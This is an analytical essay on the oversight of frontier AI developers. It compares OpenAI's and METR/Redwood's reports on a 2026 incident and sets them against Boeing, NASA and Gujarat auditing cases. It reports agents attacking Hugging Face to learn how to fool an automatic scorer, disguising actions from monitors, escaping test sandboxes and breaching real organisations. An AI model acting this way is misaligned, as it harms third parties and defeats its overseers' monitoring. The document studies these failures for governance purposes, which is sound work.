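OpenAI's oversight structure gave the overseers little reason to be involved. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack, so the veto on releases did not apply. The Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use, but that may not include models still being tested. Not For Private Gain found that the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, mostly covers models in external use.

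State officials may be able to obtain the missing information. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack, according to Axios, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Emails from the last week of June would probably show how far up the company the alert went.

### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate as well, and all three organisations published reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026) compares the results in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the outside work.

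| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | April to late July, plus planned repairs | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it after 7 July |
| Subject | The attack, its causes and the company's response | Seven questions about the agents' conduct and reasoning |
| Evidence | The company's own systems and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
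| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The outside investigators had three people on site for six days. OpenAI first offered two days and about 285 transcripts that its own search had selected. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

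The mandate agreed by OpenAI, METR and Redwood left out the questions that matter most for oversight: how well the safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The advice of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but all seven questions in the mandate concerned the agents, not the staff. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Almost all public information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing details that embarrassed it, but nobody independent has confirmed that its list of missed warnings is complete.

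The outside reviewers added a good deal of information about the agents. They counted about 1,200 that had used the message board and about 700 that had joined the attack. They also corrected the motive given in OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's shorter post of the same day gives much the same explanation as METR. The motive matters for the remedy because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

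The two reports also give different impressions of how well the agents hid their actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. Both statements may be true, but METR's is more worrying for a company that plans to rely on reading what its agents write.

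METR was frank about its own weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also wrote that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. Even without a fee, an assessor that relies on developers to invite it to future investigations is not fully independent.

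OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, check key findings. In its report, OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its lawyers, so the firm is a poor source of public assurance, however good its work.

According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in late July that developers routinely log incidents of this kind and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Developers would then no longer decide after each incident whether to bring in outside researchers, though they might still negotiate which questions those researchers could ask.

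### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the breaches dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta has also said that one of its models got into real systems during testing.

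The earliest breach therefore came at least three months before the disclosure, so Anthropic either was slow to notice it or knew about it and waited. Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it reviewed its old tests once it saw what had happened to a competitor. That would be responsible, but it would also mean that an outside event prompted the review, not the company's routine checks.

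Anthropic's formal safety procedure is badly suited to catching a fault like a test environment with an open internet connection. Its Risk Reports assess what the models could do, so a report could be correct on every point and still miss a mistake in one team's setup. To judge the Responsible Scaling Officer's performance, an outsider would need to know when the officer first heard of the breaches.

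### The pauses and a shelved release

Developers' willingness to stop work is the best evidence for in-house oversight, and in 2026 they stopped more than once.

On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack and the models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the models it meant to release next. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company says this took a great deal of engineering work and delayed its research. It does not say which person or committee made the decision, so the SSC may have insisted on the pause, approved it or only been told about it.

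Another stop came in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the run without waiting for a victim to complain and had made the matter public by 25 September, a much faster response than in June and July.

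Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This was voluntary, since the company's policy allows such pauses but doesn't require them.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive case. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October but dropped the launch after the model did not reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests. OpenAI did this even though the model had not harmed any customers and a competitor could benefit from the delay. The report attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company. If the SSC requested the delay, it would be the first the committee is known to have requested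 since its chair's testimony in May.

The other stops came after something had already gone wrong, when OpenAI was also facing subpoenas and bad publicity, so it is hard to tell good internal judgement from outside pressure. Critics could say the same of GPT-6.1 Astra, although a company that only wanted to look careful could have done so without giving up a launch.

Restarts have had less attention than pauses. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later an agent in one of its training runs got past a restriction again. There is no public evidence that it was the same run. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which implies the old rules were not clear enough.

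### Embedded evaluators

In response to the incidents, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving embedded outside evaluators permanent access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's October agreement with METR comes close to the promise, except that it excludes model architectures. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of that month feared that the company would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR. Korbak and colleagues called the METR investigation, and OpenAI's other work with outside auditors over the summer, among their proudest achievements. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR was one of four organisations it signed up in November. But OpenAI's terms, which include a ban on reading its internal Slack, are more restrictive than the promise.

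Both arrangements are too new in December 2026 to judge by results, but the summer's events offer a way to judge their terms. An assessor with standing access to security alerts could have seen the one on 27 June and asked why agents that should have been isolated were passing messages. If the developer had instead selected what data to share, the assessor might not have learned of the alert, as METR's first, narrow set of transcripts shows. The May sighting would have been even harder to learn about, because an internal team noticed something odd, and staff usually discuss such observations long before they appear in a formal report. The Slack restriction blocks access to those discussions.

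Neither company has said publicly that its embedded evaluators can halt anything. They can issue warnings, and a warning in June would have helped a great deal if it had gone to someone outside the team running the tests.

### Detection, escalation and the power to stop

OpenAI's detection failed mainly because its best monitoring did not cover the tests. Employees can fix that faster than outsiders can, and OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An outside assessor would be too slow to replace an automatic alarm, but could usefully ask beforehand which activities the alarm does not cover. A company that thinks its test environment is safe can easily neglect that question.

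Escalation was the worse failure, and more independence for the SSC would not have fixed it, because a committee cannot act on an alert it never receives. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and how severe it must be. The rules would be stronger if any escape from a test environment were reported automatically to the SSC's chair and the embedded evaluators, so that managers could not decide it was too minor to mention.

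OpenAI's staff also had the power to stop the tests in June, but the on-call staff looked at the evidence and advised against stopping them. Under a rule the company has since adopted, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most valuable reform to come out of the incident, because on 27 June the tests continued unless someone made the case for stopping. However, the responders still work for the company and will know how a pause disrupts their colleagues' work.

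An outsider's best chance of changing the outcome would have been on 7 July. The tests were already off, so waiting for a second opinion would have added a few days' delay, and the evidence of the agents' takeover was fresh. Someone with no stake in the schedule might have asked what the agents had been using the service for. Two groups of OpenAI employees already knew part of the answer.

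## What other industries show about in-house and hired assessors

OpenAI's in-house bodies have been through one difficult summer, which is too short a record to show how well separation inside an organisation lasts over years. Boeing and NASA have much longer records. Both employed their own safety assessors under rules meant to keep them independent, and investigators blamed weaknesses in those arrangements after fatal accidents. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired outside assessors, and an experiment there measured how honest those assessors were.

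### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Every new American airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which may delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, created in 2005, allows a unit of an authorised company's employees to approve designs, witness tests and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has held an authorisation since 2009.

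After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress required an expert panel, whose review of the arrangement is in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members, who are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it while they do the FAA's work. But Boeing pays them, and some also work for it as technical experts.

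The main argument for delegation is that the FAA couldn't repeat all of Boeing's work. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post that favours delegation, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Similarly, no outside assessor could repeat all of a frontier developer's work.

The FAA intended the programme for low-risk, well-understood designs, so its own staff could concentrate on new or critical ones. On the MAX, it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

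Under IEC 61508, novelty is a reason for more independence, and the MAX had an important new feature called MCAS. This software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Bad readings triggered it in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

### Pressure on the unit's members

In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. More than 520 answered, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their two roles. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure got the survey from a whistleblower.

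Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But a reporting channel doesn't remove the pressure, and frontier developers' internal channels have the same limit. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on unit members.

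The committee also found several cases in which Boeing's representatives raised a safety concern inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2026, when staff saw the warning signs but word apparently never reached the committee that oversees safety.

The regulator performed badly too. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on two issues, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In a 2020 FAA survey, 56% of employees in the aircraft certification service thought that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. When FAA staff examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash, their draft report found that Boeing had complied with the rules, so in ISO 26262's terms Boeing had passed an audit even though the aircraft was unsafe.

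Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which examined only Boeing's unit. Other evidence favours delegation. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and between 2010 and 2018 American airlines had a single passenger death. Delegation can evidently coexist with a very good safety record, at least where most designs are familiar.

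### What changed after the crashes

In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business units. The unit now belongs to the office of the chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer. But since 2019 all of Boeing's other engineers have also reported up to the chief engineer, so both groups still answer to the same person, one step below the chief executive. In 2022 Boeing added an ombudsperson to advise unit members.

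The FAA panel spent a year on its review, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. It found that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them:

- Boeing could still punish a member through pay, or through the ranking that decides who goes first in a furlough.
- Some members reported unrequested changes of assignment after they raised concerns.
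- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones.
- A member's company supervisor, who influenced the member's pay and career, took part in the yearly audit of the member's certification work.
- Boeing gave the panel no measurements showing whether its reforms worked.

Dismissal is therefore only one threat to an in-house assessor. Even if only the board could fire him, the people he may have to refuse would still decide his pay and promotion.

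The panel also heard that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. In August 2023 the FAA moved to let Boeing issue them again. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The plan stopped after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024.

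The second attempt was much better. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that both had comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026. The comparison is fair because both judged the same kind of aircraft from the same factories. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and Boeing's staff knew they were being compared, so the result is weaker evidence of how they will behave once the comparison ends. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* reported in November that the inspector general was again examining the FAA's oversight of manufacturers.

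AI developers could copy the method. An outside team could repeat a random sample of a developer's safety tests and publish how often it reached a different result.

### NASA's safety staff and the shuttle programme

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch.

After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, an inquiry criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left the safety staff short of resources, people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that much of this was still true, though it had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of its own. In meetings, its staff could either accept the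 programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

At NASA, resources and competence were closely connected, because a skilled assessor without money for tests has to rely on the project's own results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has two AI researchers and no known staff, is in a similar position.

The board recommended that NASA move control of technical requirements, and of any waivers of them, from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. Spaceflight Now reports that the authority would also verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly, and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA's safety office would have its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

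It matters who decides what counts as an anomaly. Foam had come off on earlier shuttle flights without disaster, and managers had grown used to it. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement in June 2026 when they advised against stopping the cybersecurity tests.

NASA later created technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. The people who hold this authority are NASA employees, but their funding comes from outside the programmes they check. They report through a separate line to senior officials such as the chief engineer, and unresolved disputes can go as far as the head of the agency. This arrangement roughly matches the separate internal organisation that IEC 61508 accepts, and it provides more separation than Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer.

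The flight record can't show whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011 and lost no crew. But NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three. NASA also changed the fuel tank, which would have made later flights safer even without the reform.

The board expected resistance to its reforms inside NASA. It also warned that vigilance after an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time", so it wanted changes to the organisation and not just greater care. The same warning applies to AI developers' pauses in 2026, most of which came in the weeks after an incident.

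### Auditors in Gujarat

For years, many industrial plants in Gujarat had to have an environmental audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. These auditors were independent organisations in the sense of IEC 61508.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. 3ie, a body that supports impact evaluations, gives the sample as 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers placed 233 of them at random in a new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

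1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, that covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
3. Independent technical agencies revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

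Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. These reports kept clients happy and gave the regulator no obvious reason to question them.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also polluted slightly less, by about 0.2 of a standard deviation on average. Duflo and colleagues compared randomly chosen groups, so these differences almost certainly came from the new rules and not from the kind of plant or the skill of the auditors.

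The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It also didn't include in-house auditors, so it doesn't show whether a plant's own staff would have been more honest. It does show that hiring an outside firm can produce worthless assessments when the client controls the assignment and the fee.

Most of the outside assessment now planned for frontier AI, including the Illinois audits, resembles the old Gujarat system because the developer chooses the assessor. Anthropic comes closer to the new Gujarat system by having its trust approve the reviewers of Risk Reports, but reviewers who meet its conflict-of-interest rules may still want to be hired again.

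Under a version of the Gujarat reform for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign an assessor to each major model and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Few organisations are qualified, so the draw might include only three or four, and some of those would have to drop out because of conflicts of interest. Even so, an assessor who had annoyed one developer would still get work.

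### Who pays, who can punish and who decides

The three cases differ less by whether the assessor was an employee than by who controlled the money, the assessor's future and the final decision:

| Arrangement | Who paid the assessor | Who could punish an unwelcome finding | Who made the decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's unit during MAX certification | Boeing | Boeing's managers | The unit for most tasks, the FAA for the rest | 39% of those surveyed felt undue pressure |
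| Boeing's unit after 2021 | Boeing | New supervisors on paper; old ones kept some influence | The unit, under FAA supervision | Less interference, but retaliation still possible |
| NASA's safety staff before 2003 | The shuttle programme | Programme managers, through the budget | The programme | Weak challenge to the programme's analysis |
| NASA's technical authorities | NASA, outside the programme | Officials outside the programme | The authorities, on requirements and waivers | No crew lost, but too few flights to judge |
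| Gujarat's old audits | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else | The regulator | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A central pool | Nobody at the plant | The regulator | Far fewer false reports and less pollution |

Of the four conditions drawn from the engineering standards, separate resources seems to matter most. Assessors who depended financially on the people they checked did badly whether they were employees or contractors. Separate management helped less than it appeared to on paper, because Boeing's engineers could move to a new reporting line and still take instructions from the old one. Competence wasn't enough by itself, since Boeing's unit had plenty of it in 2016.

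Release authority is harder to judge. Boeing's unit held much of it on the FAA's behalf, and its members had to rule on aircraft that their employer urgently wanted to sell. NASA gave its technical authorities control of requirements and waivers, a narrower power that doesn't make them responsible for the launch schedule.

These cases do not show that a well-protected insider is as good as a well-protected outsider, because none of them compares the two on a difficult judgement about a new design. The comparison of alternate weeks at Boeing comes closest, but it covered a routine check of finished aircraft.

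### How far the comparison holds

The FAA writes the standards for Boeing's unit, decides which tasks to delegate to it, audits it and can take a power back, as it did for more than six years with the MAX's airworthiness certificates. Nobody has comparable control over an in-house body at a frontier developer. Boeing's experience therefore probably overstates how well such a body would perform, even though the FAA supervised Boeing poorly at times.

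Aviation and pollution control also have agreed technical criteria. A unit member who refuses to approve a part can point to a regulation, and a technician who repeats a smokestack measurement can show that the auditor's number was wrong. Assessors of frontier models mostly have to argue about whether a safety case is convincing, so a manager has more room to disagree and an outside checker has less to measure. Repeating their tests would catch false results but would not reveal that a test was badly chosen.

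NASA is a closer match in one respect, because no outside regulator had to approve a shuttle launch. Like a frontier developer, NASA built or bought the system, judged the risk and decided when to launch. But it had no shareholders, and it flew the shuttle a few times a year, which gave assessors far more time to ask questions than they would have at a developer that releases a major model every few months.

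The aviation and spaceflight cases are also a biased sample, because Congress and presidents order inquiries after disasters, not after an in-house safety unit prevents one. The Boeing and NASA cases show how internal separation fails, but we can't estimate from them how often it does.
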